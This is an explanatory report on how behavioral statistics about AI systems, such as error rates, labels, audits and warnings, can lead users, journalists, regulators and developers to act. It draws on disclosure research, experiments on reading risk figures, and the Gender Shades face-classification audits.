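# Which statistics about AI behavior the public and journalists can act on

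## What acting on a statistic means

A behavioral statistic is a number that summarizes what an AI system did, either in use or in a test. Examples include the share of a chatbot's answers that contain an invented fact, a driverless car's crashes per million miles, and the number of people whom a face-scanning camera matched to the wrong name. Developers publish some of these numbers, often in a system card, the report that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. Regulators, academics and newspapers produce others. Such numbers cover only part of what people want to know. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) sorts the questions a user might ask about an AI system into nine kinds. One kind concerns the system's performance, and others concern why it gave a particular output or what would have changed that output.

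Acting on a behavioral statistic means making a different decision because of it, not just reading it, repeating it or worrying about it.

### Who can act, and how

The simplest response is for users to avoid the product or keep it for tasks where an error does little harm. They can also check the outputs they depend on, complain and sue. Buyers, such as a hospital or a police force, can refuse the purchase, demand a test on their own data or write an error limit into the contract. Reporters can compare the number with the company's claims and look for people counted in it. Regulators can open an inquiry, demand records, impose a fine or press for a recall. Courts can award damages or stop a use. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024, *AI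 auditing*). Investors can act too. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists shareholder action among the uses of an audit, which is a test of a system by people outside the team that built it.

The developer can change the system or withdraw it, and hardly anyone else can. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines what followed 1,060 incidents in a public repository of AI harms and controversies. Design changes followed 112 of the incidents, and AI companies initiated 109 of those. Regulators led 220 of the 357 investigations and imposed nearly all the penalties, while the media led 77 investigations. When affected users took part, they mostly protested or sued, and they almost never shaped the remedy. The incidents were included whether or not a statistic had been published about them, so the counts show who takes each kind of action but not how often a statistic leads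 to one. Most readers don't work for the developer, so they can act on a statistic only by protecting themselves or giving the developer a reason to act.

### The action cycle

Researchers who study disclosure laws have long asked how a published fact becomes a reason to act. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a six-step chain called the action cycle. A rule compels disclosure, which produces new information. Users perceive and weigh the information, then act. The discloser perceives and weighs what users have done, then responds. The idea is central to the later book *Full Disclosure*, in which *What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) illustrates it with the hygiene grades in restaurant windows.

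Suppose a law required companies to report how often their medical chatbots give a wrong dose. For the figure to get the errors fixed, a hospital's purchasing manager has to see it before signing a contract, understand it, care about it and have another product to choose. The company then has to notice the lost sale, work out that the dosing errors caused it, and find that fixing them costs less than losing the business.

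Fung and colleagues name three conditions for users to act on information. It must help them get something they already want. It must fit how they decide, reaching them in a usable format when and where they make the choice. They must also be able to understand it. The same conditions apply to the company when it interprets its customers' behavior. When the conditions hold for both users and the company, the information has become "embedded" in the decisions of each.

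They also distinguish effects from effectiveness. A disclosure has effects if it observably changes what people do, and it is effective only if that change substantially advances the policy's purpose. The chatbot company could eliminate its dosing errors by making the chatbot refuse every question about doses. That would be an effect, but whether it made patients safer would depend on where they went instead.

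Choice is the condition most often missing with AI. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "impact gap" between disclosing information and changing conduct, using training data as an example. Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects to one company's practice may find no competitor that does otherwise. *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* (Kosack and Fung, 2014), which covers public services, distinguishes a short route, in which people switch provider or press the provider directly, from a long route through politicians and officials. Someone whose face a police camera has scanned cannot switch to another police force, so a statistic is useful to them mainly through the long route, when a legislator, regulator or judge uses it.

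Few people will read a technical report. Shen and colleagues therefore propose designing disclosure rules to serve intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain the disclosures to everyone else. The public would then depend on these intermediaries, and *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) warns that third parties may have agendas that fit poorly with the interests of the people they claim to represent.

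A disclosure rule written for investors can miss harms to other people. Companies listed in the United States must report risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with 1,901 AI incidents. About 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its filing in a way specific to the incident. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases involving system failures, but in 2% of those involving damage to the information ecosystem, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Investors could penalize a company, but these harms mostly fall on other people, and a company has little reason to tell investors about harms that it does not expect to lose money over.

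In their original model, Fung and colleagues had in mind laws that force an organization to report on itself, but outsiders produce many of the best-known numbers about AI. When outsiders produce a figure, the company discloses nothing and may dispute it. The company still has to take the last two steps of the cycle, which are to notice the reaction and decide what to do.

### Rates and their denominators

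Understanding a statistic is harder than it looks, because several different percentages can describe the same errors. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen 10,000 customers for fraud, and 100 of them are committing it. The system flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 honest customers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 90 | 10 | 100 |
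| Honest | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group examined that has the property being looked for, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The other figures depend on which total is used as the denominator. The detection rate is the share of people with the property whom the system catches, here 90 of the 100 committing fraud, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the system wrongly flags, here 990 of the 9,900 honest customers, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, here 990 of 1,080, or almost 92%. As a natural frequency (a count of cases instead of a percentage), that is 11 of every 12 flags.

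The 10% and the 92% describe the same 990 people, so the bank could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 10% while a critic could truthfully reply that 92% of the system's accusations are wrong.

The gap comes from the low base rate. With 99 honest customers for every fraudulent one, a modest error rate among the honest customers produces far more flags than a high detection rate among the fraudulent ones. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the false discovery rate is *f*(1 − *b*) divided by the sum of *f*(1 − *b*) and *db*. If the base rate rose to 10% and the system stayed the same, it would produce 900 correct flags and 900 wrong ones. At a base rate of 1%, the bank would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.9% to reach the same false discovery rate. A false discovery rate measured in one population therefore cannot be applied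 to another with a different base rate.

The statistic a person needs depends on the decision they have to make. An honest customer choosing a bank wants the false positive rate, which is their chance of being wrongly flagged. A clerk reviewing a flagged account needs the false discovery rate, and a rate of 11 in 12 is a strong reason to check before freezing the account. The head of the fraud department will ask about the 10 fraud cases the system missed. A regulator may care most about the number of people wrongly flagged, 990, because each of them could have a complaint.

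### Six questions for a published number

The cycle and the arithmetic together suggest what to ask of any behavioral statistic.

1. What does the number count? A flag, a wrongly flagged customer and a customer who lost an account are different events. Fung and colleagues describe reporters who treated factories' disclosed pounds of toxic pollution as a measure of danger to the public, which pushed managers to cut pounds when they should have been cutting toxicity and exposure.
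2. Out of what? Without a denominator, a count cannot separate a worse system from a busier one.
3. Against which baseline or rule? A baseline is the figure with which one compares a result, such as the record of human staff or of an earlier model. The bank's system reaches the right result for 9,000 of its 10,000 customers, and 90% accuracy sounds respectable. A system that flagged nobody would be right about 9,900. Where a law or a contract sets a limit, the limit can take the baseline's place.
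4. Who did the counting, and who published? Birhane and colleagues distinguish internal auditors, who have a contract with the company they examine, from external auditors, who have none. External auditors struggle for access to the system. Internal ones get in, but the client may decide what they look at.
5. Who responded? This is easy to get wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reviewed 163 reports that carried a database's tag for official responses from developers or deployers, and 97% of them did not meet the definition of a response.
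6. What changed? Companies talk much more often than they repair. Xiao and colleagues found a public statement from the responsible party in 51% of their incidents, a change to the design in 10.57% and the end of a product or feature in 4.43%.

### Cause and selection

The last two questions can lead readers to credit a statistic with a change that something else caused. If a newspaper publishes an error rate in March and the company ships a fix in June, the published rate may have prompted the fix, but so may a lawsuit, a lost contract or an update scheduled since January. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of one of its tools from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis. Birhane and colleagues point out that the announcement came only after a privacy group, the Electronic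 Privacy Information Center, had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. The audit may have contributed to the changes, but the sequence of events doesn't show how much.

Timing can make a statistic seem influential when it wasn't, but it can also hide real influence, because managers who know a number is coming sometimes act before it is published. According to Fung and colleagues, manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures became public. An observer who looked only at what happened after publication would have missed that promise.

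Some evidence shows that a statistic caused an action more convincingly than the order of events does. A regulator's order may cite the statistic as a reason. The company may fix only the fault that the test counted and leave similar faults alone, or similar companies that nobody tested may carry on as before. Experiments would be stronger evidence still, and they exist for public services. Kosack and Fung reviewed 16 experimental evaluations of schemes that gave people in developing countries information about services such as schools and clinics. Some schemes worked very well and others appeared to do little. Nobody randomly assigns bad publicity to AI companies, so claims about cause in this field usually rest on documents and timing.

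Selective coverage can also make statistics seem to lead to fixes more often than they do, because people judge from the statistics they have read about rather than from all those published. Suppose that 1,000 statistics about AI behavior appear in a year and 50 of them lead to a fix. Reporters and scholars write about all 50, because a fix is newsworthy, and about 50 of the other 950. Half of the statistics they cover will then have led to a fix, compared with 5% of all those published.

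Two studies disagree about how effective journalism is, probably because they drew on different cases. Birhane and colleagues judged it the most effective of the kinds of audit they compared, but their evidence came from ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets doing such work. Xiao and colleagues drew on a much wider set of incidents and concluded that journalistic investigations rarely lead to accountability on their own. One of their examples is an analytics system at the Rikers Island jail in New York, which stayed in use after a ProPublica exposé. The wider set seems the better guide to how often reporting succeeds, though the famous investigations are more useful for learning how it succeeds.

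Even the wider set comes mainly from news coverage and other public sources. Xiao and colleagues caution that it may over-represent high-profile cases. It may also miss changes that companies made internally and never disclosed, so some statistics that seem to have had no effect may have led to an undisclosed fix.

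## Experiments on how lay people read error rates and risk labels

For decades, psychologists have studied how people read risk statistics, often with medical examples, and researchers have recently run similar studies with AI. In some studies, participants answer questions that have right answers. In others, they report whether they understood, how far they trust the system or how confident they feel. Only the first kind is good evidence of comprehension, because people can feel well informed and still be wrong.

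### Natural frequencies

Suppose that 1% of women who attend a routine breast screening have cancer, and that the mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and about 9.6% of women without it. When asked how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer, people tend to guess far too high.

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* restates the problem in natural frequencies. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also test positive. So only 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive, about 7.8%, have cancer.

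Both versions carry the same information, but the percentages take more work to interpret. With the percentages, the reader has to apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, as in the formula from the fraud example. With the counts, the reader only has to divide 80 by 80 + 950, because both numbers already reflect how few of the women have cancer.

In 1995, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage were among the first to compare how people reason with probabilities and with frequencies. According to a literature review, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, 22% of their participants answered correctly with probabilities and 48% with frequencies. Medical students gained more in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. Averaged over four tasks, 7% of their inferences were correct with probabilities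 and 45% with natural frequencies. The share rose from 1% to 59% on one task and by about 30 percentage points on each of the other three.

People can also learn to convert probabilities into natural frequencies themselves. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynecologists, of whom 21% could work out from probabilities what a positive mammogram meant. After they were trained to do the conversion, 87% could. This comparison tests the training as well as the format, so it doesn't show how well untrained doctors would do if they were simply given the natural frequencies.

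On average across studies, most people still get Bayesian problems wrong when the numbers are given as natural frequencies. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that 4% of participants solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. To find out why the rate was still so low, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked participants to write down their calculations. Many had converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder again. The researchers suspect habit, since German schools teach students to solve these problems with probabilities. Some students may also think that counts are not proper mathematics.

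How much natural frequencies help also depends on the reader. In research summarized by *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, grids showing natural frequencies helped patients with poor number skills the most, and inexperienced business students gained more from the format than experienced managers did. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, find that psychologists disagree little about how to write problems that more people can solve and argue mostly about why the methods work.

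All of these experiments made participants calculate the answer, but whoever publishes a statistic can do the calculation for readers. If the bank publishes the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate as counts, it makes the problem easier, but going by the meta-analysis figures, most readers would still get it wrong. The bank would do better to publish the answer as well: "of every 12 customers flagged, 11 are honest."

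Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, advise against writing risks as "1 in N", a format that people understand poorly. A larger N means a smaller risk. Most people can see at once that 4 in 1,000 is more than 3 in 1,000, but comparing 1 in 250 with 1 in 333 takes some thought.

### Absolute and relative risk

Suppose an update to a medical chatbot reduces wrong doses from 2 in every 1,000 answers to 1 in every 1,000. That is a relative reduction of 50% and an absolute reduction of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The company will probably advertise the 50%. A hospital that expects 10,000 answers a month needs the absolute figures to work out that wrong doses should fall from about 20 a month to about 10. The relative reduction would also be 50% if errors had fallen from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000, which would still be too many for hospital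 use.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research showing that people with poor number skills understand statistics better when they are given as absolute rates and as frequencies such as "3 out of 10" instead of "30%".

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) doubt that this advice carries over to chatbots. They argue that it assumes a limited set of actions with countable outcomes, whereas people can ask a chatbot anything, its answers vary, and nobody can reliably say how often a prompt leads to harm. They conclude that developers should instead show users where harm is likely to arise.

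A single harm rate for a general-purpose chatbot would mean little, but narrower rates are possible. A tester can ask a chatbot 1,000 dosing questions and publish the share it gets wrong, as long as the tester states that the rate applies to those questions. Users would then learn where the harm arises and how often it arose in the test.

### Facts boxes

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the Drug Facts Box to help readers weigh a treatment's benefits and harms together. It is a one-page table of numbers showing how often good and bad outcomes occurred. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, uses the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as an example. The box shows that the drug's two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and it gives figures for serious harms such as brain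 swelling and bleeding.

According to the same article, people in randomized trials who received the box understood more and made better-informed treatment choices than people who received standard drug information. But standard drug information is a weak comparison. Brick and colleagues cite an experiment in which the comparison group read official US drug leaflets, which are long and difficult and don't contain the same facts about benefits and harms. A box may outperform such a leaflet because of its contents rather than its layout. They also found that the results of every published experiment had favored fact boxes and that none of the statistical tests had been specified in advance, so they suspected that some unfavorable results had gone unpublished.

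In their own trial, they gave a census-matched sample of 2,305 UK residents information about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults. Half saw a table and the rest saw the same facts in prose. With the information still in view, everyone then answered 12 questions, such as how many of 100 children who took antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum.

The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations compared with prose. If scores follow a bell curve, the average table reader did better than about 65% of prose readers. The advantage held at every level of education and skill with numbers. When participants answered from memory about six weeks later, the advantage had shrunk to 0.12 standard deviations. Tables therefore seem most useful when people can look at them while making a decision, as they can with a hygiene grade in a restaurant window,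 and less useful for teaching facts to remember.

The people who saw the table answered more questions correctly than those who read the prose, but they didn't feel any better informed. Researchers who only asked participants whether they understood their options, the benefits and the risks would have missed the improvement.

Drug leaflets can also make it hard to tell which of the listed symptoms the drug causes. Patients may report symptoms that have nothing to do with the drug, so readers need a comparison group to judge. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* describes a randomized survey that tested whether readers could make this distinction using standard leaflets or alternatives, including drug facts boxes. As the title indicates, the alternatives helped. A count of harms among people who use an AI system needs a comparison group for the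 same reason.

### Error tables and impact cards for AI

The table of flagged and unflagged customers in the fraud example is a confusion matrix, which sorts a system's predictions into right and wrong ones of each kind. Many non-experts struggle to read one. Bogucka and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Hong Shen and colleagues redesigned this kind of table. Comprehension improved significantly when the labels used terms from the situation and a flow chart showed the order in which to read the numbers. The bank could replace "false positive" with "honest customer flagged" and start from the 10,000 customers before splitting them into groups.

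A readable error table could also help people say which errors they would accept. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, built on such displays in a small preliminary study about diagnosing cancer. Participants chose between pairs of systems, and an algorithm inferred from their choices how much worse they considered one kind of error than the other. Patients and doctors could use such a method to decide how a test should weigh each kind of error before anyone publishes a score.

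An impact assessment report describes an AI system's purpose, data, accuracy, benefits and risks, and is usually written for experts. Bogucka and colleagues condensed one into a single card and recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. The two hypothetical systems were a supermarket checkout that recognizes faces and a license plate reader in the supermarket's car park. Each participant used a card for one system and a full report for the other, and wrote an email supporting or opposing each system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

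| | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

People in all three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card, and 70% of the public preferred it. Members of the public still wrote slightly weaker emails with it than the experts did.

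It is less clear that the card's readers understood more. Emails scored well if they were specific and used varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations. The card covers these topics under its headings, so participants could write a good email by finding the relevant lines and rephrasing them. The scores measure how well an opinion is supported, which is useful when complaining to a company, but they don't show whether the writer could interpret an accuracy figure or notice a missing one. Some participants thought the card too simple, and one developer worried that it left out part of the big picture.

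In an experiment that Bogucka and colleagues cite, non-experts found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than a long one, but they considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading the short one. A company that wants to look trustworthy may therefore prefer the longer description, even though its customers find it harder to understand.

### Labels that seem clear

Many proposals for communicating AI statistics borrow from the labels on food and appliances. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI or software, about a label modeled on the European Union's energy label. It graded an image-recognition model on energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness, and combined these into an overall grade. The interviewees liked the label and made more than 50 remarks about how it could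 help with decisions. One compared it to shopping for a washing machine.

Many interviewees also misread the label or were unsure what it meant. Robustness on this label meant how well the model handled images deliberately altered to cause errors. One interviewee thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinates, although the model sorts pictures and doesn't write text. Others couldn't tell what a green mark meant or how the separate measures produced the overall grade. Several didn't notice the icons' colors until they saw a second label. Most interviewees had technical jobs, so the general public would probably make at least as many mistakes. Fischer and colleagues counted remarks and didn't test comprehension, so nobody knows what share of readers would misread each part.

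A familiar format such as a letter grade can make a number seem clearer than it is. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that grades AI models from A+ to F− on four large-scale risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. The grades combine results from 19 benchmarks, and visitors can open each grade to see the tests behind it. They can also switch from a model's average result to its worst result on each test item. Across 18 models, that switch lowered scores by 14 to 37 points.

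Twenty-one volunteers explored the site and rated how well they understood it. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, and the same number said they understood which direction was better. Only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent, and 12 were confident they knew what was missing from it. The sample is tiny and the researchers did not test the volunteers' understanding, so even the 20 may have been mistaken. Still, the gap between 20 and 10 deserves attention, because someone who knows that a B is better than a C may not know that both grades come from test questions and are weak evidence of how often a model will cause harm in use.

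In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) propose nutrition labels for AI that summarize how chatbots affect their users. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, and an AI judge decided whether each model had shown a helpful behavior or avoided a harmful one. The models showed the helpful behavior in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%.

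The denominator of the second figure is a set of scenarios that the researchers built to test for particular behaviors, each with a simulated user. The figure can help someone compare models on those scenarios, but it doesn't measure the rate of harm among real users. A label would have to say so prominently, because a parent could easily read the figure as a warning that chatbots harm users in nearly half of their conversations. Chatbot behavior is harder to label than the sugar in a packet of food because it depends on what the user says.

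A risk label can also include only what testers have measured. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed the metrics that researchers use to test hiring software for bias. Only one of 21 could express the probability of an unfair outcome, and 75% of the time the results came with no estimate of how much they might vary. Two systems with the same average can carry different risks. For example, a traditional legal rule of thumb treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's rate. If two systems both average 85%, the one whose results vary more will fall below 80% more often. Wilson and colleagues propose an AI Risk Report Card that would include this uncertainty, and call for experiments on whether it helps readers.

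### Warnings, wording and trust

Companies often give a warning where they could publish an error rate. Chatbots commonly display a line such as "AI can make mistakes", which is true of every chatbot and so doesn't help anyone choose between them. Zhou and colleagues tested whether more detailed warnings would work better. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the standard line. The other four read cards about risks, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards described either general risks or health risks, with or without an explanation of how chatbots work. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

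Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones did. Explaining how chatbots work had no clear additional effect. The cards also made participants less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for help with a health condition. Participants still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship.

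The researchers had expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health information. Instead, confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants' comments suggest a reason, as many wrote that they should verify important information but few said what they would check or how. One concluded that a chatbot was either useless or needed "a structured way of using it".

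Lower trust isn't always better. Before reading any cards, the people who knew least about chatbots trusted them most, so some reduction seems reasonable. But the experiment didn't test whether participants could tell good answers from bad ones, so it can't show whether their trust ended up at the right level. Confidence is no better as a measure, because a person can be confident and wrong. Every group also saw some kind of warning, so the results show that the cards had more effect than the standard line, but not whether the standard line has any effect.

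Critics often blame the public's misunderstanding of AI on misleading wording, especially language that treats software as a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such language by editing real articles about chatbots and recommendation systems. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models think, while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The analysis covered 815 US participants, who answered questions about responsibility for harm, human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society before and after reading.

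The choice of wording had little or no immediate effect. When both kinds of technology were combined, the results on all but one measure favored the conclusion that the two versions affected readers similarly, and the remaining result was inconclusive. After reading unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, a separate group of 97 people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The result on safety testing is less certain because the questions before and after reading were different and their order was fixed, which may explain part of the shift.

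Hou and colleagues leave open whether human-like language affects people who encounter it every day for years. In a single article, the reporter's choice of facts probably matters more than whether the verb is "thinks" or "computes", so an editor with limited time would do better to check the denominator of a reported rate.

### From understanding to action

Counts that share a stated denominator and tables that show benefits and harms side by side have the best evidence for improving comprehension. For AI systems, the evidence favors error tables labeled in everyday terms. Impact cards help people write a better-argued email. Energy-style labels, letter grades and nutrition labels are popular ideas, but the support for them so far comes from people's opinions of them, not from tests of what people understood.

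Better comprehension doesn't necessarily change what people choose. Brick and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative, and those who saw the table answered much like those who read the prose. The researchers had predicted this because they chose treatments with no clearly best option, so understanding the facts gave people no reason to all give the same answer. A test of whether understanding leads to action would need a case in which the facts clearly favor one choice.

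Medical researchers have measured how the presentation of statistics affects people's choices. *Impact of effectiveness information format on patient choice of therapy* (Harmsen, Jarbøl and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized trial in general practice that tested whether the way doctors present a drug's effectiveness changes the therapy patients choose. The recent AI studies did not measure real choices. Bogucka and colleagues came closest. They asked members of the public to write to whoever had installed the system, and developers and compliance experts to write to an ethics committee, but the systems were hypothetical, so there was nothing to fix. Zhou and colleagues, Emmerson and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues asked people for their views and didn't observe whether anyone stopped using a product, checked an answer or complained.

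Older laboratory studies do measure a small action, whether people accept or reject an AI system's advice on a task with a known answer. Zhou and colleagues report that in such studies, showing people how uncertain a system is can reduce their overreliance on it. Explanations of the advice have made people follow it more often without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In a 2019 laboratory study, Yin and colleagues examined how a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy laypeople observe for themselves affect their trust in it.

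Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, argue that experiments of this kind should account for deliberation and for what people already believe about the technology. Jurors, for instance, hear lawyers argue about the evidence and reach a verdict together, whereas most participants in an online study read a number and answer alone.

None of these studies recruited journalists as a group, even though Emmerson and colleagues list them among the people who encounter claims about the safety of AI models. This omission matters if most of the public learns about AI statistics from the news, because a reporter who confuses a false positive rate with a false discovery rate passes the mistake on to readers. The doctors who misjudged mammograms before their training show that professionals can misread such numbers.

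People who understand a statistic may still be unable to use it. Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people in US public defense, including lawyers who represent defendants too poor to hire their own, about software that the government uses as evidence. The software included facial recognition and DNA analysis programs. The lawyers wanted test results to challenge the software's reliability, but companies and police often withheld the details. Judges and jurors tended to accept the software uncritically, and independent experts were hard to find and pay for. When a judge allowed a defense team to examine a tool closely, prosecutors or the company sometimes withdrew the evidence. This helped the defendant, but the tool escaped scrutiny and the government could use it against someone else.

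## Gender Shades and error rates for named products

Some companies sell face-analysis software to almost anyone, whereas defense lawyers often can't examine the software that the government uses against their clients. A customer's program sends a photo over the internet and gets back an answer, such as the person's likely age or sex. In 2017, two researchers used three of these products as any customer could and measured how often each was wrong. All three companies later released versions that made far fewer errors, so this is a good case for asking whether a published number led to a fix.

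### The first audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. These products classify a face as male or female. None of the three companies reported accuracy on existing gender classification tests in its documentation.

The usual photo sets were poor tests because they contained few people with dark skin. In IJB-A, a US government set, only 4.4% of the subjects were darker-skinned women. The researchers therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin types, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They judged each person's sex from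 names, titles and appearance.

The table gives the share of faces that each product labeled with the wrong sex.

| | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of 93.7%. Its software got about 80 of the 1,270 faces wrong. About 56 of those errors were among the 271 darker-skinned women, and none were among the 385 lighter-skinned men.

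The overall score also depends on who is in the photos. If Microsoft's software had made errors at the same rates on a set with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall accuracy would have been about 98%. The software would have been no more accurate for darker-skinned women, but they would have made up a smaller share of the photos and so lowered the score less.

MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that two of the products had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for women with the darkest of the six skin types, while random guessing would give 50%.

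The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern. Every error Microsoft's software made on the South African photos was on a darker-skinned woman.

### The second audit

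The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on December 19, 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results on February 9, 2018, and the published paper named the companies. IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on August 21, 2018, using the same photos. They added Amazon's Rekognition and a product from Kairos, a small face-recognition firm.

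| | Named in first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The named companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 percentage points (IBM) and 30.4 points (Face++). IBM's new version still misclassified about one in six of these women. Amazon's error rate for the group was 31.37% and Kairos's was 22.50%, although neither company's product made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

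These rates leave out any face that the software failed to detect. If a product misses darker faces more often than lighter ones, the published gap understates how much worse it works on darker faces.

### Whether naming the companies caused the fixes

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the first audit motivated the named companies to act. The three named companies had the three lowest error rates for darker-skinned women in 2018, but with only five firms, this is weak evidence. There are ten ways to choose three firms from five, so if the researchers had picked the firms at random and naming had no effect, the named firms would still have the three lowest rates one time in ten.

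The researchers chose Microsoft and IBM partly for their large market shares, Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had spoken publicly about the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the results and had a reason to respond to them, so it's a poor example of a company unaffected by that audit.

A bigger problem is that nobody ran the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women might have been 49% that year and then fallen as much as IBM's, or it might not have changed at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't say how fast the companies that the first audit didn't name were improving. Amazon and Kairos also updated their products before the second audit named them in January 2019. Kairos announced its update in October 2018 and Amazon in November, according to *Note to Press* (2019), a critique of the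 audit's press coverage published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. But Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it wasn't "specifically a response to her paper". If so, IBM started about six months before it received the results. Puri also said that the company had addressed Buolamwini's questions directly, including her photo set. Face++, which improved the most, said the least in the English-language sources that Raji and Buolamwini searched.

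The audit probably affected what IBM and Microsoft tested before releasing their products, and perhaps how soon they released them. It probably didn't prompt IBM to start its work. For Face++, the only evidence that the audit had an effect is the timing.

The improvement may also be smaller on other photos, because a company that knows which test it will face can tune its product to that test. Raji and Buolamwini accept that the products may do worse on other faces. They say they had not shared the photos with any company, but the first paper included an invitation to download them and enough detail for a company to rebuild the set.

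### Amazon's objections

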